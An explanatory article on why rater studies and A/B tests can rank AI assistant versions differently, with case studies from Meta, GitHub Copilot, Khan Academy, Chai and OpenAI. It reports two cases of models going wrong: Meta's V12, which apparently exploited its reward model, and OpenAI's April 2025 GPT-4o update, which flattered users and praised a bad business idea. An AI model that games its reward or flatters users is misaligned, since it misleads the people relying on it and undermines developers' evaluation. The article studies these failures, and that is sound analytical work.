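# Why human raters and real users can disagree about AI assistants

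## What rater studies and live metrics measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs built on large language models. Their developers change the underlying model often, and they use rater studies and A/B tests to decide whether each new version is better than the one it would replace. In a rater study, the developer asks or pays people, called raters, to judge replies from both versions. In an A/B test, the developer gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users and, without asking them to judge it, records whether they come back the next day, how many messages they send, and whether they press the thumbs-up button. Live metrics are numbers computed from these records.

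Rater studies and live metrics can rank the same pair of models in opposite order. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, because a rater's verdict and a user's return visit are different events, involving different people at different times. When people treat one measure as the truth and the other as a poor approximation, they usually favor the user data, since users are more numerous and unpaid.

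### How a rater study works

The choice of prompts affects a test's result. Many developers take prompts from their product's own logs. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges and no single character supplies more than 3%. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), by Li, Nath and colleagues on another Meta team, describes a test set of 4,832 cases for a program to score, which leaves out conversations with only one exchange. Both choices are defensible, but a model with strong opening replies would do better on the first set. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced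 Google's chatbot Meena, warned that the way a fixed prompt set is built biases the test.

Some studies let raters choose their own topics. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants, at £9 an hour. They balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant picked a subject and wrote at least three messages to two anonymous models side by side. A program flagged low-effort messages, such as single words, and participants with three warnings had to leave. Other studies use trained staff from outside firms, as Meta's do, or unpaid visitors who vote on a public website.

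The instructions raters receive matter as much as who the raters are. Meta's raters rank replies by how engaging they are, and also mark replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase. Meena's raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Petrova and colleagues asked every participant five questions about the same pair of conversations, and the share of ties ranged from 10% on the overall winner to 65% on trust, ethics and safety. So a study may find a clear difference between two models on one question and almost none on another.

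Raters can score each reply separately, say from one to five, or compare two replies to the same prompt side by side and pick the better one. They can use either method to judge a single reply or a whole conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares all four combinations. Side-by-side comparison doesn't require raters to agree on what "four out of five" means, but it only ranks the replies. A model can win most of its comparisons with useless replies if the other model's replies are worse.

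Studies usually summarize side-by-side comparisons by win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. The same votes can produce different win rates depending on how a study counts ties. If model A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 40% of all comparisons, 57% if ties are dropped, and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Petrova and colleagues count each tie as half a win, while other studies drop ties.

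When there are many models, researchers often turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A 55% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of only about 0.2 on this scale, and equal strengths give 50%. The same formula serves to train reward models, which predict which reply people would prefer. Developers use reward models, or LLM judges (language models that score replies), when human raters would take too long or cost too much.

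Raters can either read an existing conversation or have one themselves. Reading is cheaper, and many raters can judge the same text. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) lists repetition, inconsistency and forgetting as problems that only show up over several turns and that tests on single replies therefore miss. Readers also have to guess how satisfied the original user was. Raters who chat don't have to guess, but after the first pair of replies, the conversation can continue from either one. Meta picks one at random to continue from, regardless of which one the rater preferred, so that the history favours neither model. Petrova and colleagues instead sent each new message to both models. This keeps the user's messages identical, but a follow-up question may suit one reply better than the other.

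### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to a test group, which gets the new version, or a control group, which keeps the current one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour larger than chance can explain must come from the version. At Meta, each group typically receives 10% of the traffic. *ATLAS* (2026), about an assistant on the Chinese services platform Meituan, reports a test with nearly two million users in each group.

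Each person usually stays in one group throughout an experiment. But *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that the developers of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring assistant, assign versions by conversation in most experiments, so a student may get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. This yields more independent data points, but return visits can't be used to compare the versions, because a student who comes back may have been in both groups.

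The readout window is the period over which the developer counts. It was seven days in both Meta programmes and fourteen at Meituan. Windows and traffic are scarce, and Li and colleagues write that a typical experiment gives a result for only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare. This makes offline evaluation appealing. Offline evaluation is any test of a model without giving it to live users, whether raters, a program or another model does the scoring. Its result is a proxy, a measure used in place of the outcome of interest because it is cheaper or faster to obtain.

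Engagement, the outcome that many A/B tests target, has two parts. Breadth is how often a user is active at all, and depth is how much active users do. Nie and colleagues define them for each group as

breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ days in the window)

depth = total activity of all users ÷ number of users with any activity

where activity might be messages sent. Lift is the percentage change of either number in the test group relative to the control group:

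lift = 100 × (test value ÷ control value − 1)

Breadth and depth can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Ten control users are tracked for seven days. Four of them are active, for 7, 4, 2 and 1 days, and together they send 100 messages. Breadth is 14 active days ÷ 70 possible days, or 0.20, and depth is 100 messages ÷ 4 active users, or 25. The test group behaves identically, except that a fifth user is active for one day and sends five messages. Breadth rises to 15 ÷ 70, an increase of 7.1%. Depth falls to 105 ÷ 5, or 21, a decrease of 16%, although nobody sent fewer messages. Depth leaves out inactive users, so a version that attracts more light users can look worse on it.

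Retention tracks users for longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. Chai Research, the company behind the paper, cares most about day 30, which it can measure only after keeping the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days. It therefore first screened candidates for about twelve hours on mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. Only those that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day test with at least 10,000 new users per group. Looser measures of retention are also common. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant, counts anyone who returns within seven days, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) mentions daily, weekly and monthly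 returns.

A user signal records one user's reaction to one reply. Meta's list includes thumbs up, thumbs down, a "love" emoji, written feedback, and whether the user continues the chat within ten minutes. Chai records how often users ask for a reply to be regenerated (the retry rate) and the star ratings they give when prompted. SkillChain adds dwell time, the seconds a user spends on the page with the reply. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, so its natural signals are whether the programmer accepts, dismisses or ignores each suggestion. Averaging any of these signals over a group of users produces a live metric. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) computes most of its metrics per user before comparing groups, which keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result.

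Every lift needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Lift is a ratio of two estimates, and an error in the lower one distorts the ratio unevenly, so Nie and colleagues use a method called Fieller's theorem. Write T and C for the average outcome in the test and control groups, and s and u for the standard errors of T and C (the typical size of their chance error). The 95% interval contains every ratio r for which

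(T − r × C)² ≤ 1.96² × (s² + r² × u²)

The calculation keeps every ratio that could plausibly have produced the two observed averages by chance. If the resulting range of lifts excludes zero, the developer calls the lift statistically significant. If the range includes zero, it remains unclear whether the lift is positive or negative. Li and colleagues count such cases as no decision, without claiming that the true effect is zero.

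Testing more metrics also makes a false positive more likely. If a developer compares two identical versions on twenty independent metrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant lift at the 95% level is 64%. The Copilot team names its target metrics before each experiment and treats the others as guardrails, which should not get worse while the targets improve. It does not adjust statistically for the number of metrics.

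### Two meanings of "online"

In product work, an "online" experiment is an A/B test on live traffic, and any evaluation before it is "offline". Some dialogue researchers use the words differently. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, call an evaluation online when the person who chatted with the bot also judges it, and offline when a third party reads the log afterwards. A paid rater who chats with an unreleased model is therefore online in their sense but offline in the product sense, which Meta uses. A finding that offline ratings miss what online ratings catch could be about the gap between live traffic and pre-release tests or the gap between participants and third-party readers, and evidence for one gap is not evidence for the other. "Live" is a safer word for the first sense of online, and "taking part" for the second.

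### Where the two methods differ

| | Rater study | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone who agreed to judge, usually for pay | Whoever uses the product during the window |
| Task | A set prompt, someone else's conversation, or a topic chosen for the study | Whatever the user came to do |
| Unit judged | One reply or one conversation | One user's behaviour over days, or one reaction to a reply |
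| Time of judgement | Right after reading or chatting | During use and for days or weeks afterwards |
| Waiting time | Often absent, because the replies already exist | Part of every exchange |
| Stakes | The rater's pay rarely depends on whether the advice works | The user lives with the result |

The table describes typical cases. The study by Petrova and colleagues let people choose their topics, which brings it somewhat closer to the right-hand column. Even so, a participant who needs a topic for a paid task differs from someone with a tax form due. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) considered measurements on actual users more reliable because these users bring real tasks and arrive in larger numbers, but noted that experiments on them can give real people a bad experience.

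### An invented example: the slower model wins

In this invented example, a developer has two models. Model A writes careful replies that take twelve seconds to arrive, and model B writes slightly weaker ones in four seconds. Raters compare the finished replies to 2,000 prompts, with no ties allowed, and prefer A's 55% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 53% to 57%, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

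Then the developer gives each model to 100,000 users for a week. Users come back more often to B, the model that lost the rater comparison. Breadth is 0.300 with A and 0.306 with B, a lift of 2.0%, with an interval from 1.1% to 2.9% (assuming a standard deviation of 0.30 between users).

To find out why, the developer adds a third group, which gets B with a delay that slows it to A's speed. Breadth in this group is 0.295, below A's, so users also favour A when the speeds are equal. The raters were right that A's text is better, but B is still the better product, as the A/B test found, because it is eight seconds faster.

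*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On days when a model's provider was congested, its replies arrived late for reasons unrelated to the visitor. Doubling the wait had no detectable effect on votes, with an interval of −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 points, from a base of 23%. Part of the reason for the difference is that a vote compares two replies, so a delay that slows both cannot change which one wins, even though the visitor still has to wait.

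The evidence for the other half of the example, the return visits, is weaker. Chen and colleagues found no detectable effect of waiting on whether visitors came back within seven days. The better-known evidence comes from web search experiments described in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009), in which Google delayed results for one group of users and not for another. Users whose results were delayed by 0.4 seconds made 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.76% fewer in the next three, and their search rate took time to recover after the delay ended. Whether assistants lose return visits in the same way is an open question, and the 2.0% above is not an estimate.

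### Three situations that people call disagreement

Sometimes the conflict is only chance error. If the developer in the example had collected 200 comparisons, the interval around A's 55% would have run from 48% to 62%. If the A/B test had covered 1,000 users per group, the interval around the same 2.0% lift would have run from −6.5% to +11.3%. The two results would still point in opposite directions, but neither would have established which model was ahead. The developer can resolve this by collecting more data. A developer with many past tests can also use statistical correction to estimate how much of the mismatch is noise.

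The example as described is a different case, because both measurements are correct but are of different things. Adding more raters and users would only confirm the disagreement. The developer needs to decide which quantity matters for the choice at hand, or needs a faster version of A.

In the remaining case, one measurement is faulty because it does not capture what its users think it captures. Chen and colleagues document an example from compar:IA, which sometimes saved money by answering a repeated prompt with a stored reply. Stored replies appeared all at once, while normal replies appeared gradually as the model wrote them. Across 265 texts that visitors judged in both forms, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. This is a fault if the votes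 are read as a ranking of the models' writing, because a model whose replies were stored more often would lose ground for a reason unrelated to its writing. Chen and colleagues point out that it is not a fault if the ranking is supposed to cover the whole service, because delivery is then part of what people are judging.

Live metrics can be faulty in the same way. If automatic refreshes of the app are logged as visits only in B's group, B's breadth goes up even though nobody has returned. A hundred times as many users would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the error.

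## Company experiments that used both measures

Testing many pairs of models with both a rater study and an A/B test would show most clearly whether raters and users agree, but companies rarely publish such results. More often they publish an A/B test alongside scores from a program, a reward model or an LLM judge, or they run the rater study and the A/B test on different pairs. In *SkillChain*, for example, raters compared the finished shopping assistant with one that followed hand-written instructions, and across 300 queries they preferred the finished one overall. The A/B test compared the finished assistant with its own previous version, and return visits within seven days rose by 1.6 percentage points. Both results favored the finished assistant, but they don't show whether raters and users would agree about either pair.

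### Meta's character models before launch

Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail their work on the AI characters in Meta's apps. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions, V1 to V15, starting from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Seven versions came before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight came after.

The team trained each version in much the same way. It trained reward models on its raters' rankings of replies, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make the chat model more likely to give replies that the reward models scored highly. To check a new version, the team gave it and the old version the same prompts and counted how often the reward model scored the new reply higher. This percentage is also called a win rate, although raters don't make the comparisons. Until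 the launch, raters also compared each new version with the previous one side by side.

Rater win rates over the previous version ranged from 50.2% for V4 to 52.5% for V7. Nie and colleagues give no confidence intervals, which matter when margins are this small. With no ties, distinguishing 52.5% from 50% would take about 1,500 comparisons, and distinguishing 50.2% from 50% would take about 240,000.

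The results against a fixed opponent are more convincing. V3 won 37.4% of its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and V7 won 46.2%. Adding up the four small steps from V3 to V7 with the Bradley–Terry formula gives an expected win rate of about 43% for V7, which roughly matches the measured result. Raters still preferred GPT-4o at launch. Nie and colleagues report no A/B test against it, so it is unknown whether users would have preferred it too.

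Three of these versions also went into small A/B tests, each against the version before it, on a fixed set of characters.

| Version | Rater win rate | Reward-model win rate | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | +0.84% | +3.2% |
| V3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | +0.40% | +2.6% |
| V4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | +0.62% | +2.1% |

All six lifts are positive, so raters and users agreed on the direction each time, but the intervals for V3's breadth lift and both of V4's lifts include zero. From V2 to V4, the raters' margin and the depth lift both shrink while the reward-model win rate grows. Two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six, so this is only a hint that the reward model was already diverging from the human choices it was supposed to predict.

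### Eight launches

After the public launch, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version against the version then in use. Reward models replaced raters in the offline comparison. In the table below, "user traffic" means conversations from the live product, and "internal traffic" means test conversations by staff and contractors.

| Version | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic | Breadth lift (95% interval) | Depth lift (95% interval) |
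|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (−1.7 to +1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to +8.0) |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% (+0.7 to +2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to +6.0) |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% (+0.9 to +3.3) | +3.8% (+0.4 to +7.3) |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% (+3.5 to +5.5) | +18.2% (+15.8 to +20.7) |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% (−0.4 to +0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% (+1.6 to +2.7) | +19.4% (+17.2 to +21.7) |
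| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% (+6.5 to +11.2) | +11.2% (+7.4 to +15.2) |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (−0.1 to +0.9) | +5.0% (+4.0 to +6.0) |

Six of the eight models had positive lifts in both breadth and depth, and for four of them (V10, V11, V13 and V14) both intervals were above zero. Nie and colleagues count seven, but their own figures show that V8 lost a little breadth, well within chance error. The record is still strong, and gains of 18% and 19% in depth are far too large to be due to chance.

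It is less clear how the gains relate to anyone's preference for the replies. V9 was the first public version that could generate images on request, and V10 could decide to add one unasked. Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% rise in breadth over a text-only baseline to image generation, which is nearly all of V9's gain. A team with only the launch result might have thought better writing caused the gain.

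### How V12 went wrong

V12 came out on 25 November 2024. Its failure makes most sense as a sequence.

A reward model learns from a limited set of replies that raters have ranked. During reinforcement learning, the chat model produces new replies, receives scores for them, and shifts towards whatever scored well. If the reward model overrates a stylistic habit, training strengthens that habit. The replies become less like the ones raters ranked, so the scores become less reliable as they rise. The usual check, the win rate, doesn't catch this because it also comes from a reward model and goes up whether the replies have improved or have only become better at scoring well.

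V12's win rate on user traffic rose to 70.7%, the highest of any version, while its win rate on internal traffic fell to 43.7%, the lowest. In the A/B test, breadth didn't change and depth dropped by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had fitted V12 too closely to the user conversations used to build the reward model, making it worse at conversations in general. The team also had a second kind of reward model, which takes both replies as input together, but didn't use it in reinforcement learning. V12's win rate under that model was 66.8%, the highest of the four versions with a published figure. Both kinds of reward model were trained on the same rankings, so they may well have shared the same errors.

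In this case, the scores that conflicted with users' reactions came from a reward model trained on rater preferences, not from a new panel of raters. Nie and colleagues don't report having a panel compare V12 with V11. Raters might have disliked V12 as much as users did, which would mean that only the reward model was wrong, or they might have liked it, which would mean that raters and users disagreed.

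The reward model may have been at fault. A reward model trained on rankings up to 18 October 2024 predicted raters' choices only 51% of the time in the next batch of live chats, and 56% of the time for ready-made conversations. V12's training reward also may not have come from rater preferences alone. Nie and colleagues cite V12's failure as one reason for keeping predictions of user signals, such as thumbs-up, out of reinforcement learning, but they don't say what V12's reward contained.

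Meta then decided that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, ideally at about 60%, and that a wide gap between the user and internal figures should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to these limits, but they report a win rate of 68.1% for V14, which had the largest breadth gain of all. V11 also exceeded the limit, at 66.5%, so applying it strictly would have blocked two of the best launches.

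The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly, at 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But this rule is based on one failure, so nobody can say how often it would raise a false alarm. That one failure also makes it hard to judge how well the reward model predicted live results, because the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the depth lift is 0.1 across all eight launches but 0.5 without V12.

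### GitHub Copilot: 20 candidates and five benchmarks

Meta's record covers one kind of offline score, while *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* covers five offline benchmarks for code suggestions. Microsoft's team put 24 candidate models into A/B tests. It stopped four tests early, mostly because interim results were clearly bad, and compared the other 20 candidates' live results with their benchmark scores.

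No panel of raters scored each candidate on any of the benchmarks. People were involved in other ways, or not at all.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests | Suggestions in replayed editing sessions | People labelled reference suggestions as good, acceptable or bad; an LLM judge scores anything that matches none of them |
| Augmented HumanEval | Whether code still passes its tests after the model fills a gap | Scoring is automatic |
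| Output View Kind | What form suggestions take, and how often the model makes none | Counting is automatic |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Suggestions in recorded situations, grouped by what happened to an earlier suggestion | Programmers had accepted or rejected earlier suggestions; an LLM judge scores the new ones |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | 19 cases based on known failures | Staff testers found the failures; an LLM judge marks pass or fail |

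In phase 1 of the work, the new model handled edits near the cursor and far from it. In phase 2, it also took over completing the line at the cursor. The team calculated correlations for each phase using the candidates' ranks. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

One correlation changed sign between phases. The team compared how often a model made no suggestion on the Output View Kind test with the number of accepted characters that programmers still had in place five minutes later. The correlation was +0.28 in phase 1 and −0.19 in phase 2. For characters still in place after 30 seconds, it was +0.24 and −0.31. A team could have concluded from phase 1 that models should make fewer suggestions, but the phase 2 results didn't support that.

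There may be no lesson in these correlations, though. Each rests on eight to ten experiments, and with ten, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant. None of the correlations the team shows was significant after it corrected for testing so many pairs. Unrelated measures would produce weak positive and negative values like these, but so could a modest real relationship with so little data. Leaving out four candidates that had mostly done badly also makes a relationship harder to see.

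Pseudo-Online Evaluation has the most encouraging results. Its benchmark is built on what programmers did with earlier suggestions. Candidates with more judged acceptances per judged rejection tended to have fewer dismissed suggestions in live use, with correlations of −0.71 in phase 1 and −0.45 in phase 2. However, the interval for phase 2 includes zero, running from −0.92 to +0.34.

The Simulation Tests total, which does include people's judgements, is harder to interpret. Higher totals correlated weakly with more accepted suggestions (0.25 and 0.05) and much more strongly with more dismissed ones (0.84 and 0.60). This pattern would arise if the total favoured models that simply make more suggestions.

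Some of the mismatch comes from the editor, which decides when and how to show a model's suggestions, rather than from the quality of the benchmarks. The team kept the final model fixed and tested an editor change that stops ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Both groups had the same model and therefore the same offline scores, so no test of the model alone could have predicted the difference.

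Staff testers also noticed problems that the A/B tests had not revealed. In the second round of experiments, two candidates met the team's criteria both offline and live. When the testers then used them at work, they found that the candidates made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. The team wrote the 19-case benchmark in response.

Limited precision is one plausible reason why the live test showed no clear problems. For the model the team eventually chose in phase 1, the estimated change in dismissals was +16%, with an interval from −3% to +35%. This counted as no significant regression, but it is compatible with users dismissing a third more suggestions than before. User surveys can be just as imprecise. During an internal test of the final model, 25 of about 200 heavy users replied to a survey. Three thought suggestions had improved, and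 22 noticed no difference.

### When users react to the change

Offline tests of single replies leave out whatever the user does next. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* describes an example from Khan Academy. A separate program checks students' math and passes notes to the tutor, Khanmigo. When the developers cut the advice on what the tutor should do from these notes, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5% less often, which was one of their aims.

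But cognitive engagement fell by 18.1%. This is Khan Academy's measure of whether students work through the problem with the tutor or just ask for the answer, and it is scored by an LLM judge trained against teaching experts. The developers think students who didn't get the answer kept asking for it, based on observation rather than a further experiment. The number of turns per conversation rose by 7.7%, which could have been mistaken for an improvement if viewed alone. Khan Academy's offline tests score one reply at a time, so they could have shown that the tutor withheld answers but not how students responded. The developers acknowledge this limit and rely mainly on live experiments.

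Offline and live results are more likely to agree when both count something the assistant does. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant that can pass users on to a human agent. When the developers replayed past conversations, fewer of the new version's replies passed the user on or offered to. In a small A/B test with about 1,300 users in each group, the share of replies that sent a user to an agent on request also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%.

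The effect on users' behavior was less clear. The rate at which they solved their problems themselves rose by 5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +12. The rate of actual handovers to human agents hardly changed, going from 8.6% to 8.2%. A later, larger test established that users solved more problems themselves, but the gain was smaller than first estimated.

### Chai's blended chatbot

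An older experiment shows how a product might do well with users for a reason that a comparison of single replies cannot detect. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a larger model makes a better chat companion, using three small models on Chai's app, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Their "Blended" chatbot picks one of the three at random for each reply. The chosen model receives the whole conversation so far, including replies from the other two.

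Lu and colleagues tested Blended, each of its components and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on separate groups of new users for 30 days. They give the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. Blended had higher retention and engagement than GPT-3.5, which they put at 175 billion parameters, and used about a twentieth of the computation per reply. No raters took part, so the claim that users found Blended more entertaining and useful is an inference from how much they used it.

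If raters had compared single replies to a fixed set of prompts, and the three small models had won 40%, 45% and 50% of the time against GPT-3.5, Blended would have won 45% of the time, the average of the three, because each of its replies comes from one of them at random. Blended can never beat its best component on a test like this, but in the A/B test it had higher engagement than any of the three. If that result is right, the benefit must come from mixing the models within a conversation, and Lu and colleagues think users liked the added variety. Differences in waiting time may also have played a part, since GPT-3.5 ran through OpenAI's own service and the paper compares amounts of computation rather than response times.

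The choice of day matters to the result too. Lu and colleagues summarize retention with the formula

log(retention in test group ÷ retention in control group) = a + b × log(day)

where a is the gap on the first day and b describes how the gap changes afterwards. They used one of the small models, Pygmalion, as the control. Blended had a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Vicuna, the 13-billion-parameter model, had a = −0.4 and b = 0.9, which means that it lost more users at the start and then held on to the rest better. If both curves continued, Vicuna would eventually overtake Blended, so the winner depends partly on when the developer stops counting.

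### What production tests can and cannot show

An A/B test assigns users at random, so it can establish how a change affected those users' behaviour during the test. A rater study can't do that, and neither can a comparison of usage before and after a launch. The result combines the effects of everything that differed between the groups, which may include a new model, a new picture feature and a faster server. It is also relative to a particular baseline. V13's 19.4% and V14's 11.2% come from different months and different baselines, so they don't show that V13 was the better model.

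When a developer tests many candidates and reports the one it chose, the published figure is inflated because part of that candidate's advantage is luck. Copilot's final configuration reduced dismissals by 10.1%, with an interval of about ten points either way. If ten candidates with no effect on dismissals were each tested with that precision, the best-looking one would still show a drop of nearly 8% on average. The Copilot team weighed many metrics when choosing, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The team warns about the problem and notes that the drop is no longer significant once it corrects for the 12 metrics it reported. Retesting the chosen candidate on new users would remove this bias.

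Companies also decide what to publish after seeing the results. They are less likely to publish a test that embarrasses a current product or helps competitors. They do sometimes publish unflattering results. Meta reported V12's failure, and Microsoft published an analysis that found few meaningful correlations. But Meta reported the failure after recovering from it, in a paper about a process that worked.

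Candidates also go through a less visible selection before any user is involved. The later Copilot candidates had to do well on the 19 cases, then on the other four benchmarks, then in staff testing, before they reached an A/B test. Before the 19 cases existed, the team screened candidates with the other benchmarks. Most developers screen candidates similarly because they don't want to give users a bad model. As a result, published results can include models that did well offline and then disappointed users, but hardly any that did badly offline and would have pleased them. Even Li and colleagues, who set out to measure how well offline predictions match live results, could include only versions that someone had chosen to give to users. To measure how often users would have liked a rejected model, a company would have to A/B test a random sample of the harmless candidates that its offline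 tests had rejected.

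## Two ChatGPT launch decisions in 2025

OpenAI reversed course on ChatGPT twice in 2025. In April it withdrew an update that users in an A/B test had liked, and in December it stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a slower, stronger model. The company released few numbers about either decision, so the evidence is mostly its own explanations, interviews with employees and, for the December decision, one unnamed source. Case reports like these can show how a process failed once, but not how often it fails, because launches that go wrong attract most of the attention.

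### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI updated it regularly to improve its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four kinds of checks the company ran before a launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
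| Expert testing | Experienced staff chatted with the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on topics such as suicide | No objection reported, but no test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The problem turned out to be sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with a user in ways that sacrifice truth or the user's interest.

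Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI picked this version. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Engineers had built many candidates, and the company gave some users the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the article nor OpenAI gives the size of these effects.

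Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI could have easily checked the warning, for example by giving HH and the current version a few hundred bad ideas and counting how often each praised them. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

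OpenAI decided to trust the metrics. It began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

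### How thumbs entered the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. An invented example shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns even if the existing reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering reply 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

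candid reply = 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.5 + 0.3w

The flattering reply wins once w is above one third. With a weight of 0.3 training favors candor, and with 0.4 it favors flattery.

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but its explanation is similar. It believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes thumbs data probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs clicks and that the chat model learned to exploit that reward model. That would resemble what happened to Meta's V12. Meta afterward kept predictions of user signals out of reinforcement learning.

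OpenAI's diagnosis changed slightly within a few days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The longer account of 2 May also mentions changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI traced it to overweighting exchanges that users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs reward is a likely but unproven cause.

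The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If GG was also the control in HH's A/B test, which would be normal but neither account confirms, the test compared a flattering model with a more flattering one. It could show which model users preferred, but not that both flattered too much.

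### Who disagreed with whom

In this case, the formal offline tests, the live metrics and users' own side-by-side choices all favored HH. The disagreement came from expert testers, whose informal judgement did not produce a score to compare with the other results. OpenAI expects these testers to know its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Their job was to judge whether HH behaved as the company intended, while the A/B test measured whether people used it and liked it, so the two results could both be correct.

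It is also unclear whether most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users. The company watched usage and feedback for two days before acting but didn't publish what it saw. Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most requests and failed only at personal reflection and debate, which an average over all users would hide. Flattery can also please people now and harm them later, and a short test would miss the harm.

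OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. That is reasonable, but the episode doesn't show how far a developer should trust such testers in general, because we don't know how often they feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine. Lambert writes that models which seem strange are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them. OpenAI has described one warning in detail, and did so because it was right. A team that blocked every update its testers found odd might have avoided HH but also lost several good updates.

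### What OpenAI changed afterwards

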